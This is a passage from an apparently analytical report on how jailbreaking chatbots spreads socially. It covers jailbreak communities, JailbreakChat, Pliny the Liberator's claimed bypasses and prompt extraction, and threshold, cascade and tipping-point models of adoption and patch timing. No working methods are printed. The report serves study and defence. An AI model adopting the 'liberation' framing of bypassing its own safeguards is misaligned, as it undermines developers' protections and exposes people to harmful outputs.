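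The interviews are therefore good evidence about early finders and curators but poor evidence about the people who later used what they found. A method that one person invents as a game works just as well for someone with a different motive. Many of the British users who pushed past a refusal wanted specific information. The experts rarely mentioned this motive, because they mostly wanted to know whether the model would answer and had little use for the answer itself.

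### Teachers on 4chan

The closest evidence on people with plainly harmful intentions comes from Medeiros and colleagues' study of 4chan and Reddit communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Much of the 4chan activity needed no jailbreak, so it resembles jailbreaking mainly in how people learn a skill that outsiders condemn.

The researchers used the term "educators" for contributors who share resources such as guides and models and answer requests for them. To find them, two researchers labelled 400 posts by hand, trained a classifier on those labels, and used it to label the rest. In a check on 200 other posts, it scored 0.85 for roles on a measure that combines wrong labels with missed ones, where 1 is perfect. The classifier found 3,659 educator posts, or 1.3% of the 4chan posts.

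The educator label applies to individual posts. About 90% of the educator posts were anonymous, so they might have come from a few devoted teachers or from thousands of people who each answered one question.

To see whether teaching produced new creators, the researchers had to follow individuals, which they could do only for the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images at some point. The researchers counted 71 of the 172 as having become creators, because they had first appeared in another role, nearly always by chatting. Forty of those 71 (56.3%) had interacted with an educator before posting their first image.

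That figure is the share of new creators who had met a teacher. Among all people who met a teacher, the share who became creators could be far lower. The figure also comes from people who chose to use a name on a site where hardly anyone does, and they may be unusually committed.

The 56.3% figure also doesn't show that the teachers made the difference. Medeiros and colleagues don't compare it with the rate among the 219 named users who never posted an image. If 56% of them had also interacted with educators, the link would mean very little. People who post a lot are likely both to run into educators and to end up posting images. Others may decide to make images first and then look for a teacher. The researchers suggest that the true figure may be higher, because people who were already creators when the study began couldn't count as new ones. But those people are missing from both the 40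 and the 71 used to calculate the percentage, so including them could move it either way.

Most requests on the forum went unanswered, so researchers could make a better comparison, between people who asked for a guide and got a reply and people who asked and didn't. Suppose 1,000 people ask, 40 get help, and 10 of those 40 later post images of their own. If 240 of the other 960 also do so, the rate is 25% in both groups and the teachers made no difference. If only 48 do, the rate without help is 5%, and the teachers probably mattered. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since people who ask good questions may get more answers and also be more determined. It would still be much better than the present figure, because everyone being compared had wanted to learn.

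The teachers' gains are easier to see. On this board, they earned more respect for giving people the means to make images than for linking to commercial services. When someone shared a small add-on file that makes a model depict a particular person, about 90% of the reactions were favourable, whereas 30% of reactions to commercial links were negative. Posts that shared a resource also drew reactions more often. About two-thirds got some reaction, compared with 57% of posts that shared images and 42% of requests for an image.

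### Sellers on Reddit

In the study's six Reddit forums, by contrast, the main suppliers were promoters, who posted links to commercial apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Promoters earned free credits when someone followed their link and bought something. Of 17,386 people who posted in the forums, 1,543 mentioned such an app, and about two-thirds of those shared a referral link at least once.

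The links came from many people rather than a few leaders. People who shared links did so between two and three times on average. None of the ten people who posted links most often were among the ten whose links drew the most replies. Many of the links were replies to somebody else's popular link, and the researchers suspect that automated accounts posted some of them.

A change at one app suggests that the promoters were motivated largely by rewards. They mentioned this app more than any other until October 2025, when the company gave itself the right to end its rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Promoters who believed in the product or the cause would have had less reason to stop. A reader who scrolled past hundreds of these links in the summer would have seen what looked like a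 popular practice, though much of the apparent enthusiasm was an attempt to earn free credits.

### How much a small group supplied

A second study of 4chan, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), measured supply more directly. It examined a board where people post a photograph, often of somebody they know, and ask others to turn it into sexual material. Over 41 days from late January 2026, the study identified 24,105 sexual images and videos and 16,876 requests. About three-quarters of the requests were for pictures of non-celebrities.

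The researchers defined an "active provider" as a named user who had posted at least five items, and found 61. Together, these users posted 4,981 items, and the most productive posted 780.

| Who posted | Items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| The most active provider | 780 | 3% |
| The ten most active providers | about 3,260 | 14% |
| All 61 active providers | 4,981 | 21% |
| Everyone else, mostly anonymous | 19,124 | 79% |

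Sixty-one people, a tiny part of the board's users, supplied a fifth of its material. Cui and colleagues write that the board runs on this small group of producers, but other people supplied the remaining four-fifths, and the board might well have carried on without the 61. However, the concentration could be higher than the table shows, because one anonymous person may have posted hundreds of items that nobody can link to each other.

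The evidence of influence is stronger for demand. Active providers had started the five threads that drew the most requests, and requests on the whole board peaked when the most productive provider opened a new thread. The researchers take this to mean that he drove the requests. He probably drove some of them, since people are more likely to ask when someone is there to answer. But he may also have opened his threads when the board was already busy, and 41 days is a short period for ruling that out.

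Six of the ten most active providers had also opened threads setting conditions for requests. Some accepted only private individuals, and others specified the race or age of the women. Some were more likely to help if the person asking gave the woman's name and his relationship to her. Anyone who did so had told a stranger whom he was targeting, which gave him something to hide and perhaps made it harder to back out. Of the people in these studies, these providers come closest to setting norms for a group, and they did so by deciding who got a picture, without having to persuade anyone.

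The researchers point to recognition and money as the providers' rewards. Some providers put contact details in their usernames or posts so that people could pay for private commissions, and their free pictures served as a portfolio. Seventeen of the 61 also taught others how to do the work. A provider who teaches loses some future business but gains standing, so standing may have mattered more than money to those 17.

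In both 4chan studies, the researchers inferred motives from posts. Nobody interviewed the providers or the educators, so less is known about their motives than about those of the 28 people who agreed to be interviewed in 2022 and 2023.

### Alex Albert and JailbreakChat

Alex Albert was still a student when he created JailbreakChat, a site where users voted jailbreaks up or down. He opened the project to contributors in 2023, according to his speaker profile at AI Engineer, a conference series for software developers. By April 2023, Fortune had covered the hobby in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails* (2023). Albert also wrote a newsletter about chatbots, which advertised a way to jailbreak ChatGPT in its May 11, 2023 issue. Seven weeks later, he announced in the newsletter that he was Anthropic's first prompt engineer, a job that involves working out how best to word instructions to a model.

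He later led the company's developer relations, helping outside programmers build products with its models. He returned to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in that role after the release of Claude 3. In that episode, *Claude Interpreter*, the host remarked on his "wild year" since their last conversation, when he was running the jailbreak site.

Albert's career makes sense because finding a bypass and repairing a safeguard require much the same knowledge. Inie and colleagues noticed that a few enthusiasts' collections had quickly become a resource for developers, who urgently needed people with this skill. For the participant who hoped to be hired, Albert's job would have been proof that it could happen.

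Albert's motives in 2023 are harder to establish. His speaker profile describes JailbreakChat as a collection of prompts that probe safeguards and as early work in testing models. But the profile was written years later to introduce him to a professional conference audience, and it may not match what he or his visitors thought at the time. The site served testers and rule-breakers equally well, since its votes and rankings didn't depend on why somebody wanted a working jailbreak.

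Anthropic, which presents itself as a company that takes safety unusually seriously, hired the founder of the best-known jailbreak collection. An onlooker could reasonably conclude that publishing jailbreaks was nothing to be ashamed of, which would weaken an injunctive norm against bypassing safeguards. Whether anyone drew that conclusion is unknown. Anthropic presumably wanted his skills and did not mean to endorse jailbreaking.

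### Pliny the Liberator

The clearest advocate of jailbreaking in this report goes by the name Pliny the Liberator. He posts on X, keeps his identity secret, and presents each bypass as setting a model free. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* puts his jailbreak of the model at 2:29 that afternoon, and anyone could copy the jailbreak until OpenAI patched it.

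People who bypass a safeguard normally have to justify themselves. The word "liberate" shifts that burden to the developer by casting the model as a captive and the person with the jailbreak as its rescuer. Sunstein would recognise the move, since it changes how people who bypass safeguards can see themselves. They might be proud of an act they would be ashamed of if they thought of it as tricking a filter.

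By December 2025 Pliny was leading a group of 28 hackers called BT6. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast with him and a colleague, says in its introduction that the group is committed to "radical transparency" and that Pliny had turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic. The podcast disguised both men's voices to protect their identities, so the transparency about methods and models did not extend to who they were.

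Albert and Pliny did similar things in public and ended up on different sides of the same company. The man in the interviews who wanted to embarrass OpenAI's chief executive published jailbreaks because he thought AI was dangerous and the public was too trusting, whereas Pliny objects to the restrictions themselves. A newcomer who sees only a successful jailbreak can't tell which belief motivated it, and will probably take it as a sign that bypassing safeguards is fine.

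Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Pliny announced that he had jailbroken it too. He posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including explosives and cybersecurity, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic hadn't confirmed that the instructions were genuine when VPN Central published *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

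SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company argued that a real jailbreak would have to defeat its safety classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had declined, which is possible with nearly every language model. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. The company had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous material past the safeguards.

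Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "jailbreak". Getting a model to answer after it has declined is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, so Pliny had a fair claim to one if the screenshots were authentic. Anthropic had a good case that the more important safeguard had held. Outsiders couldn't fully check either claim because they had only Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's description of its own records.

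The spread of norms may not depend much on who was right. Pliny's followers saw pictures that appeared to show a new model's safeguards failing within days of its launch. To accept the company's answer, they had to know the difference between a model's refusal and a classifier, and to care about it. A follower who missed the distinction would conclude that bypassing safeguards works, even if nobody had obtained anything dangerous.

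The American government's export-control order took Fable 5 offline the same week, but the public evidence suggests that Pliny's claim was unrelated. Neither of the two relevant passages in Willison's posts mentions him. The first quotes Anthropic's statement that the government had described a narrow bypass involving flaws in software. In the second, from a later post, Willison (2026) passed on an account by the security expert Katie Moussouris, who traced that bypass to researchers' tests of how the models handled insecure code.

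The order does seem to have affected Pliny. In July 2026 he decided to withhold a technique because he feared that it would lead to further bans on models. This is in tension with radical transparency, but it makes sense for someone who wants people to have unrestricted access to powerful models, since a ban would end that access. His reason differed from that of the Discord members who asked each other to keep jailbreaks off public sites because they were afraid of losing a method. His decision suggests that even a committed advocate considers what other users could lose through publication, though it is one decision by one person, and he had long kept his identity secret.

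### Do they cause the norm or express it?

The practice would probably have arisen without any of these people. Inie and colleagues describe failures of new models becoming public within hours of every major release, with many people looking for them at once. If Pliny had not posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o on the afternoon of May 13, 2024, somebody else would probably have posted one that week. Most British users who met a refusal tried to get past it, and they needed little guidance to ask again.

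A prominent person can matter as an advocate for bypassing safeguards even if others could have found the same bypasses. Many people could have found the GPT-4o bypass, but most of them wouldn't have called it liberation. Almost all the evidence so far covers who posted what, how often, and how many people asked for more. There is very little evidence on whether anyone's opinion of safeguards changed.

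Researchers could test how much a community depends on a prominent member by studying cases where one suddenly goes quiet for reasons unrelated to the group, such as an illness or a new job. They could compare that community with similar ones whose leading members stayed, and measure both the flow of methods and what members think others approve of.

| After the person goes quiet | Most likely explanation |
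|---|---|
| Fewer new methods, same approval | the person supplied the practice but didn't hold up the norm |
| Same methods, more open doubt about bypassing | the person's advocacy was keeping doubters silent |
| No lasting change in either | others took over, or the person had only expressed what members thought |
| Both decline | the person mattered in both ways, or approval depended on having methods that work |

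Albert's move to Anthropic is a rough version of this test. Users kept voting on JailbreakChat until at least December 2023, about six months after he took the job, which suggests the site no longer depended on its founder being an independent enthusiast. It doesn't show that he never mattered, because the voters were still using the tool he built, and nobody asked them what they thought of safeguards before or after he left.

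An experiment could isolate the advocate's contribution. Researchers would have all participants read about the same harmless bypass of an invented chatbot, with the method left out. Some would read a dry technical note and others a post describing the bypass as an act of liberation, and each version would be attributed to either an unknown account or one with a large following. If the language of liberation made participants more likely to say that bypassing is right, advocates would have some power to change minds. If only the size of the following mattered, participants would be responding to popularity, which an author can have without arguing for anything.

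The studies suggest that the term "norm entrepreneur" overstates the role of most of these people. The teachers and providers on 4chan made a practice easier for people who were already looking for it, and the promoters on Reddit wanted credits. Pliny does try to change what people think is right, but no one has measured whether he has changed anybody's mind.

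## How imitation and approval build on themselves

Bypassing safeguards could become normal in a group without anyone leading the change. One member tries a bypass, a second sees it and becomes a little more willing to try one, and seeing both of them do it persuades a third. Sociologists and economists have built several models of this process. The evidence for them comes mostly from simulations, paid experiments and ordinary websites, and hardly any comes from chatbot users.

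### Two nearly identical crowds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before he joins in. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they would gain from rioting and in how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as the crowd grows.

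In the first crowd, one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 riot. The second crowd is the same except that the person with threshold 1 now has a threshold of 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but no one joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

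Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among "solid citizens" in the second. The crowds are identical except for one person, who in the second case waits for one more person to act before joining in. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people are like from what their group ends up doing.

His general rule is that the share of people acting in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the share acting now. The process stops when the share acting no longer changes. Suppose that thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary, is 12, about four people riot under this rule. If it is 13, everyone riots. The average is the same in both cases, but the wider spread includes a few more people with very low thresholds,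 who join early and prompt others to follow.

Two writers' forums could therefore have members with almost the same opinion of chatbot refusals, and one could fill up with bypasses while the other ignored the one post about them. Someone comparing the two would probably find a difference in their moderators or morals, but it may not be the cause, since any two forums differ in some way.

That lesson applies better to small groups than to large ones. Granovetter's rioters know their thresholds exactly and never act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds came from the same bell curve, close to the critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, the riot reached nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups and failed in the rest. The researchers then let people make mistakes about 3% of the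 time on average, by joining too early or holding back too long. Within 25 rounds, practically every group had reached full participation, because somebody's impulsive act usually filled the gap that would have stopped the riot.

In groups of 1,000 this took only about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. A single member might therefore decide which way a Discord server with a dozen regulars goes. If two forums with tens of thousands of members show a lasting difference, the reason is more likely to be how interested their members were to begin with than chance in who joined.

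Jailbreaks also differ from riots in that a rioter is safer in a bigger crowd, while the developer is more likely to notice a popular jailbreak and stop it from working. More users can make bypassing safeguards look normal while making each particular bypass less useful. Granovetter's model starts from thresholds, which none of the studies of jailbreak communities described so far measured.

### When people stop using their own judgment

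Granovetter's rioters join because larger numbers make rioting safer or more rewarding. People may also follow others because they assume the others know something they don't. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can lead sensible people to ignore their own knowledge.

Suppose the members of a forum decide one after another whether a complicated new bypass is worth learning. Each has a private hunch that is right with probability *p*, and each can see earlier members' decisions but not their hunches. The first member follows her hunch. If the second member's hunch agrees with her decision, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.

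If the first two members have both adopted the bypass, the third will adopt it even if his own hunch is against it. The first member must have had a favourable hunch, which cancels out the third's unfavourable one. The second either had a favourable hunch too or had an unfavourable one and adopted on a coin toss. A favourable hunch is more likely, so the balance of evidence favours adopting. Because the third member adopts whatever his own hunch is, the fourth learns nothing new from his decision. She is in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her. This is an informational cascade, which is narrower than the cascades in which people join to be safe or respectable, such as the one in Finnemore and Sikkink's stages of norm change.

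If the bypass really is worth learning and *p* is 0.7, the first two decisions can go as follows.

| Hunches of the first two members | Probability | Both adopt | Both decline | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| First right, second wrong | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| First wrong, second right | 0.21 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Both wrong | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
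| Total | 1 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.21 |

The first two people start a correct cascade with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2 and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. If the first two differ, their decisions cancel out and the next two people start over. A cascade nearly always begins eventually, and when *p* = 0.7, the chance that it is wrong is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%.

Copying helps a member a little, because she would be wrong 30% of the time if she relied on her own hunch. But copying uses almost none of the group's information. If 100 members had told each other their hunches instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

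The 25% also depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review by the same three economists and Omer Tamuz, assumes they follow their own hunch rather than toss a coin. The second decision then reveals more, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 16%.

A recognised expert can make a group's decisions worse. If everyone knows that the first member's hunches are slightly better than theirs, the second member copies her immediately, and the whole group's decision rests on one hunch. If she is right 71% of the time, the group is wrong 29% of the time. A jailbreaker with a large following could have this effect even if he is only a little better informed than his followers.

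Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that these cascades break easily. Even a cascade of millions rests on the information of about two people, so one modest piece of public evidence can start people thinking for themselves again. They give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers had the chance to plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

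Those growers had to wait for a harvest, but a jailbreak user can paste the text into a chatbot and find out within a minute whether it works. A false belief that a particular bypass works should therefore not last long among people who try it, although methods that no longer work may keep circulating among people who don't.

She can't test so easily whether bypassing safeguards is harmless. If she shares a method and a stranger uses it to stalk someone, she will probably never hear of it. She also can't easily find out whether most people approve, because she sees the people who adopted the practice but not those who considered it and decided against it. The 2021 review makes the same point about cars, since anyone can learn how many people have bought Teslas but not how many considered buying one and didn't.

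Mistaken beliefs about harm and approval could therefore last much longer than mistaken beliefs about what works. It is less clear that informational cascades produce these beliefs about harm and approval. In the cascade model, people override their own judgment because they treat others' behaviour as evidence on a question they care about. A forum member who never wonders whether bypassing safeguards does harm isn't overriding her own judgment when she joins in.

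### Hearing it once and hearing it from several people

A disease or a piece of news can often be passed on in a single exposure, which network researchers call simple contagion. In a complex contagion, most people adopt something only after contact with several others who already have. News should travel fastest where people have scattered acquaintances who don't know each other, since each one carries it somewhere new. A complex contagion should spread better in close-knit groups, where a person is likely to hear the same thing from several friends.

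Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. He randomly assigned each person to a clustered or a random network and gave them six or eight anonymous "health buddies." In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too, while in the random networks they mostly weren't. Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies got an email inviting them to join.

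On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registrations spread more than four times as fast. People were considerably more likely to register after two buddies had done so than after only one, and slightly more likely again after three. Additional buddies made no detectable difference, but few people had that many, so the experiment could have missed an effect.

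Registering for a health forum is free and respectable. Most people would need more encouragement to do something they felt uneasy about, so the effect should, if anything, be stronger for bypassing safeguards. However, the second email may have worked partly as a reminder, so a second message from the same buddy might have done nearly as well.

The text of a jailbreak and the willingness to use it may spread in different ways. One stranger's repost is enough to bring the text from Discord to Reddit. But a person who thinks bypassing safeguards is slightly shameful may need to see several people she knows do it before she tries it herself. If so, large public collections would spread the methods, while small chat groups would do more to make using them acceptable.

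To test this, researchers would have to know how many different people each user had seen bypass a safeguard before trying it herself. Counting posts isn't enough, because five posts may all come from one enthusiast.

### How large a minority has to be

A committed minority can sometimes overturn what everyone else does. The best-known experiment on this is *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), by Centola, Becker and colleagues. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for the face and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

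The researchers then planted people in the groups who worked for them and always used a different name. In the five groups where the planted people made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, the share of ordinary participants who switched ranged from 72% to 100%. In one comparison, a single extra planted person made the difference between the new name failing and catching on.

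Centola and colleagues expressly say that the 25% is not a law of social change, though people often quote it as one. It rests on ten groups, the largest minority that failed to change the norm was 21%, and the tipping point in their model depends on how many past rounds people remember. The participants also had no reason to care which name won, they lost money whenever they differed from their partner, and the minority never wavered.

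Bypassing a safeguard is different from choosing a name, because a user gets her answer whether or not anyone else does the same. The experiment fits a forum's vocabulary better. In early 2023, people who made models misbehave hadn't yet settled on a name for it, and a determined minority could well have helped "jailbreaking" to win. The experiment's tipping point doesn't apply to the 25% of British weekly users who had tried to get past a refusal. Those users had tried it at least once, mostly where nobody could see, whereas the minority in the experiment used the new name in front of a partner in every round.

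Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, show how far the tipping point can move. They divided 1,020 people into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every round, each person chose blue or green and met a random partner. At first everybody earned more from blue. Then, one by one, members began to earn more from green. If two partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour, so the first people to try green paid the most.

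The researchers calculated the share of the group that had to defect before it paid everyone else to follow:

tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*b* / *p*)

The tipping point depends on how much a person gains from choosing the colour she prefers (*b*) relative to the largest penalty for a mismatch (*p*). When the gain is 14% of the penalty, the tipping point is 43%. It falls to 30% when the gain is 40% of the penalty, and to 23% when the gain is 54%. The model predicted that groups would abandon blue if the tipping point was below about 35% and otherwise keep it, even after everyone had come to prefer green. This prediction was correct for 96% of the groups. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and kept a norm that was costing them money.

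A forum that ridicules anyone who questions jailbreaking imposes a penalty of this kind. The gain from saying what one thinks is usually small, so *b*/*p* would be low, and close to half the members might have to object before the rest felt safe doing so. But unlike unhappy forum members, participants in the experiment couldn't leave their group.

### A random first vote

On most forums, users show approval by voting. A post may have many votes because it is good, or because a few early votes attracted more. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias*, separated these explanations by casting the first vote at random. Over five months, they manipulated the scores of 101,281 comments on a site that, according to MIT News, resembles Reddit. They gave some comments an up-vote as soon as they appeared, gave some a down-vote, and left others alone for comparison.

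The free up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), a blog post about the study, Taylor says it raised final scores by 25% on average. The down-votes had no lasting effect overall, because the readers who added more down-votes were offset by others who voted the comment back up. Taylor and his co-authors also checked whether the free votes had merely attracted more generous voters. They found little sign of this and concluded that some readers had changed their opinion of the comment.

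Early votes on a jailbreak post tend to influence later ones. If a friend of the author upvotes it right away, later readers will tend to add to the score, and a newcomer will see more approval than members would have given without that first vote. The effect could be larger on a site like JailbreakChat, which listed the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, because an early vote there also affected how many people saw the post.

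The result for down-votes is more encouraging for members with doubts, since one hostile vote didn't keep a comment's score down. But it depends on other readers being willing to correct an unfair score. Comments on a news site attract readers with many different opinions, while a jailbreak forum may have nobody willing to up-vote a comment that criticises jailbreaking.

Votes may also change what people write next. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) compared commenters on four news sites who had written posts of similar quality but got different votes. Those with bad scores went on to write more, and their later posts were worse. Good scores neither encouraged people to write more nor improved their posts. By contrast, *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues,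 2021) found that Twitter users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterwards, and found similar effects in experiments.

These findings are compatible, because the first study measured how much and how well people wrote, and the second measured how often they wrote one kind of post. Mocking a chatbot's refusal is much closer to outrage than to a thoughtful comment on the news. If the Twitter result carries over, forum members would learn from approval that people there enjoy mockery, but they wouldn't write more overall.

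### What silent members think

A newcomer learns what a group approves of from the people who speak, but they can be a misleading sample. The economist Timur Kuran studied why in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), where he used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, people weigh the benefit of expressing their real opinion against the harm to their reputation, which depends on what others say in public.

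Preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their own views, often leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think. But either can occur alone. Everyone in an office may pretend to like the boss and know that their colleagues are pretending too. Members of a forum may wrongly assume that silent readers approve of jailbreaking, even though those readers have never pretended to approve and just don't post.

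In a 1993 study of pluralistic ignorance, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students were less comfortable with campus drinking habits than they believed the average student was. Over a term, the men's own attitudes moved towards the view they wrongly thought was general, so a mistaken belief about a norm can become partly true.

Suppose 60 of a forum's 100 members disapprove of sharing bypasses and 40 approve. When a new bypass is posted, ten members comment in favour and one comments against. From these comments, the other 59 who disapprove each conclude that they are in a small minority.

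The doubters also have thresholds for speaking up. If 20 of them would object after seeing five objections, and 35 more after seeing 20, then five people who happened to object on the same day could lead to all 60 objecting. The forum would seem to have turned against jailbreaking overnight, although nobody had changed their mind. Kuran explained the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the fall of communism in eastern Europe this way. Macy and Evtushenko note that his theory is one of several that try to explain why such events surprised observers.

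A norm that rests on fear should normally be harder to shift than an informational cascade, which a single new fact can break, because members who are afraid of ridicule will keep quiet until enough others have spoken. This can happen even when people aren't mistaken about each other. In the experiment with blue and green, Andreoni and colleagues told participants how quickly preferences in their group would change, so they could work out that most members would soon prefer green. Groups could still get stuck with blue because nobody wanted to be penalized for going first.

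Pluralistic ignorance is probably less common on jailbreak forums than it was at Princeton. People join these forums because jailbreaks interest them, and most of those who dislike the practice never sign up, whereas students didn't choose Princeton for its drinking. Silent disapproval is more likely in places that people visit for other reasons, such as a writers' forum, a programming chat or a general discussion group about ChatGPT. Jokes about refusals turn up there too, and a doubter has more to lose by leaving.

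Only one of the 28 interviewees who made models misbehave recalled anyone criticising him for posting jailbreaks, and the existing evidence can't show why. Criticism may be rare because few people disapprove, because those who disapprove say nothing, or because they don't follow the people who post jailbreaks. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with an anonymous survey that asked members what they think of sharing bypasses and how they expect other members to answer. If members approved much less, on average, than they expected others to, that would be pluralistic ignorance. None of the studies of AI communities described so far included both questions.

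### Copying each other or reacting to the same thing

The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that when many people open their umbrellas at the same moment, they are usually responding to the rain and not to each other. Similarly, when a new chatbot refuses many harmless requests, thousands of users may get annoyed and rephrase their requests on the same day. The resulting burst of bypasses would look like a cascade on a graph, even if they weren't copying one another. This could explain both the outcry over Claude Fable 5 and the wave of Grok images, since many people encountered the same policy or the same permissive tool within days.

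Several comparisons could separate the two explanations.

| Comparison | If people copy each other | If they react separately |
|---|---|---|
| Refused users who had seen others' bypasses, and similar refused users who hadn't | those who had seen them try more often | both try about equally often |
| Communities that have no contact with each other | they start at different times | they start together |
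| Wording of people's first attempts | the same odd phrases keep turning up | wording varies widely |
| A day when a popular forum is down just after a launch | fewer attempts | as many attempts as expected |

The most informative comparison is between refused users who had seen a post about bypassing and refused users who had not. Suppose a new model refuses 20,000 people, half of whom had seen such a post. If 30% of those who saw one try a bypass and 28% of the others do, the refusals account for nearly all the attempts. If the figures are 30% and 10%, the posts probably mattered a great deal, provided that the two groups were alike to begin with. That is hard to ensure, because people who read such posts tend to be keener on bypassing already. On social networks, detailed records of users' past behaviour can remove much of this bias, but they help less when the behaviour is new, as it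 would be with a model released the day before. Random exposure would be better, for example if a platform first showed the posts to a random half of its users.

The other comparisons also have weaknesses. Identical wording shows that people copied a method, but it is weak evidence that they copied the attitude that came with it. A forum outage may fall on a day when few people would have posted anyway. Both explanations could also be partly true, with a refusal prompting the first few hundred attempts and imitation the next few thousand.

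To run the first comparison, researchers need to know what each person saw and when, whether the chatbot had refused their requests, and when they first tried a bypass. They also need the same information about people who never tried one. None of the studies of AI communities covered here has all of this. Studies of posts lack data on who read the posts, and chat logs don't record what users had been reading.

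The closest evidence comes from the game Tensor Trust, whose database records which attacks each player had faced and which ones the player used later. The database shows how methods spread, but not whether approval spreads too.

Much of the missing information probably exists, but different companies hold it. A chatbot's developer has records of refusals and of attempts to get around them, while Reddit and Discord have records of what they showed their users. Linking the two sets of records would raise serious privacy problems. A developer could avoid most of these by asking a random sample of users whose requests were refused, with their consent, where they first heard about getting around refusals and how many other people they thought did it.

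## What happens after a patch, a forum ban or a deleted model

People can copy a bypass only if they can find it and it still works, so companies try to make bypasses harder to find or stop them from working. A developer can patch its hosted model, a platform can ban a forum, and a website can delete a downloadable model, but none of these measures removes everything users had.

| Action | What users lose | What they keep |
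|---|---|---|
| A developer patches a bypass | that method, for everyone at once | the forum, the habit and any other method that works |
| A platform bans a forum | the meeting place and its old posts | the methods, and contact with each other if they regroup |
| A host deletes a model | one place to download it | every copy that somebody has already made |

### How fast a patch has to be

Suppose 50 people know a bypass and the number doubles every three days until the developer patches it. The figures are invented, because none of the studies covered here measured how quickly a bypass passes from person to person. The number of people who know it when the patch arrives is

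people = 50 × 2^(*T* / *d*)

where *T* is the number of days until the patch and *d* is the number of days the group takes to double. After 12 days the group has doubled four times and 800 people know the bypass. After 30 days it has doubled ten times and 51,200 know it.

| Patch arrives after | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 200 | 100 |
| 12 days | 800 | 200 |
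| 15 days | 1,600 | about 280 |
| 30 days | 51,200 | 1,600 |

Only the ratio of *T* to *d* matters, so halving the time to the patch has the same effect as halving the speed of sharing. Either change reduces the 51,200 to 1,600. Each extra day of delay also lets more people learn the bypass than the day before. Between day 3 and day 6, 100 more people learn it, compared with 25,600 more between day 27 and day 30.

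In practice, patching faster often helps more than slowing the sharing. A patch stops the bypass from working for everyone who knows it, whereas slower sharing only keeps it from people who haven't heard of it yet. If all sharing stopped on day 30, 51,200 people would still have a working method. Sharing may also be slow because members are hiding the method from the developer, who then takes longer to find it. If a secretive group doubles every ten days but the developer needs 60 days to notice, 3,200 people end up with the bypass, four times as many as when it spread openly and the developer patched it on day 12.

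Slower sharing matters more when a patch will take a long time, perhaps because the obvious fix would also block many harmless requests. Real patches can take much longer than 30 days. The oldest of the five most effective jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 had been online for more than 240 days.

A patch disables a bypass for everyone, but people remember that it worked. Suppose 1% of those who learned the old bypass now watch for the next one, which also starts with 50 people of its own. If the developer patched the old bypass on day 12, the new one starts with 58 people and takes about 29 days to reach 51,200. If the patch came on day 30, it starts with 562 and takes about 20 days.

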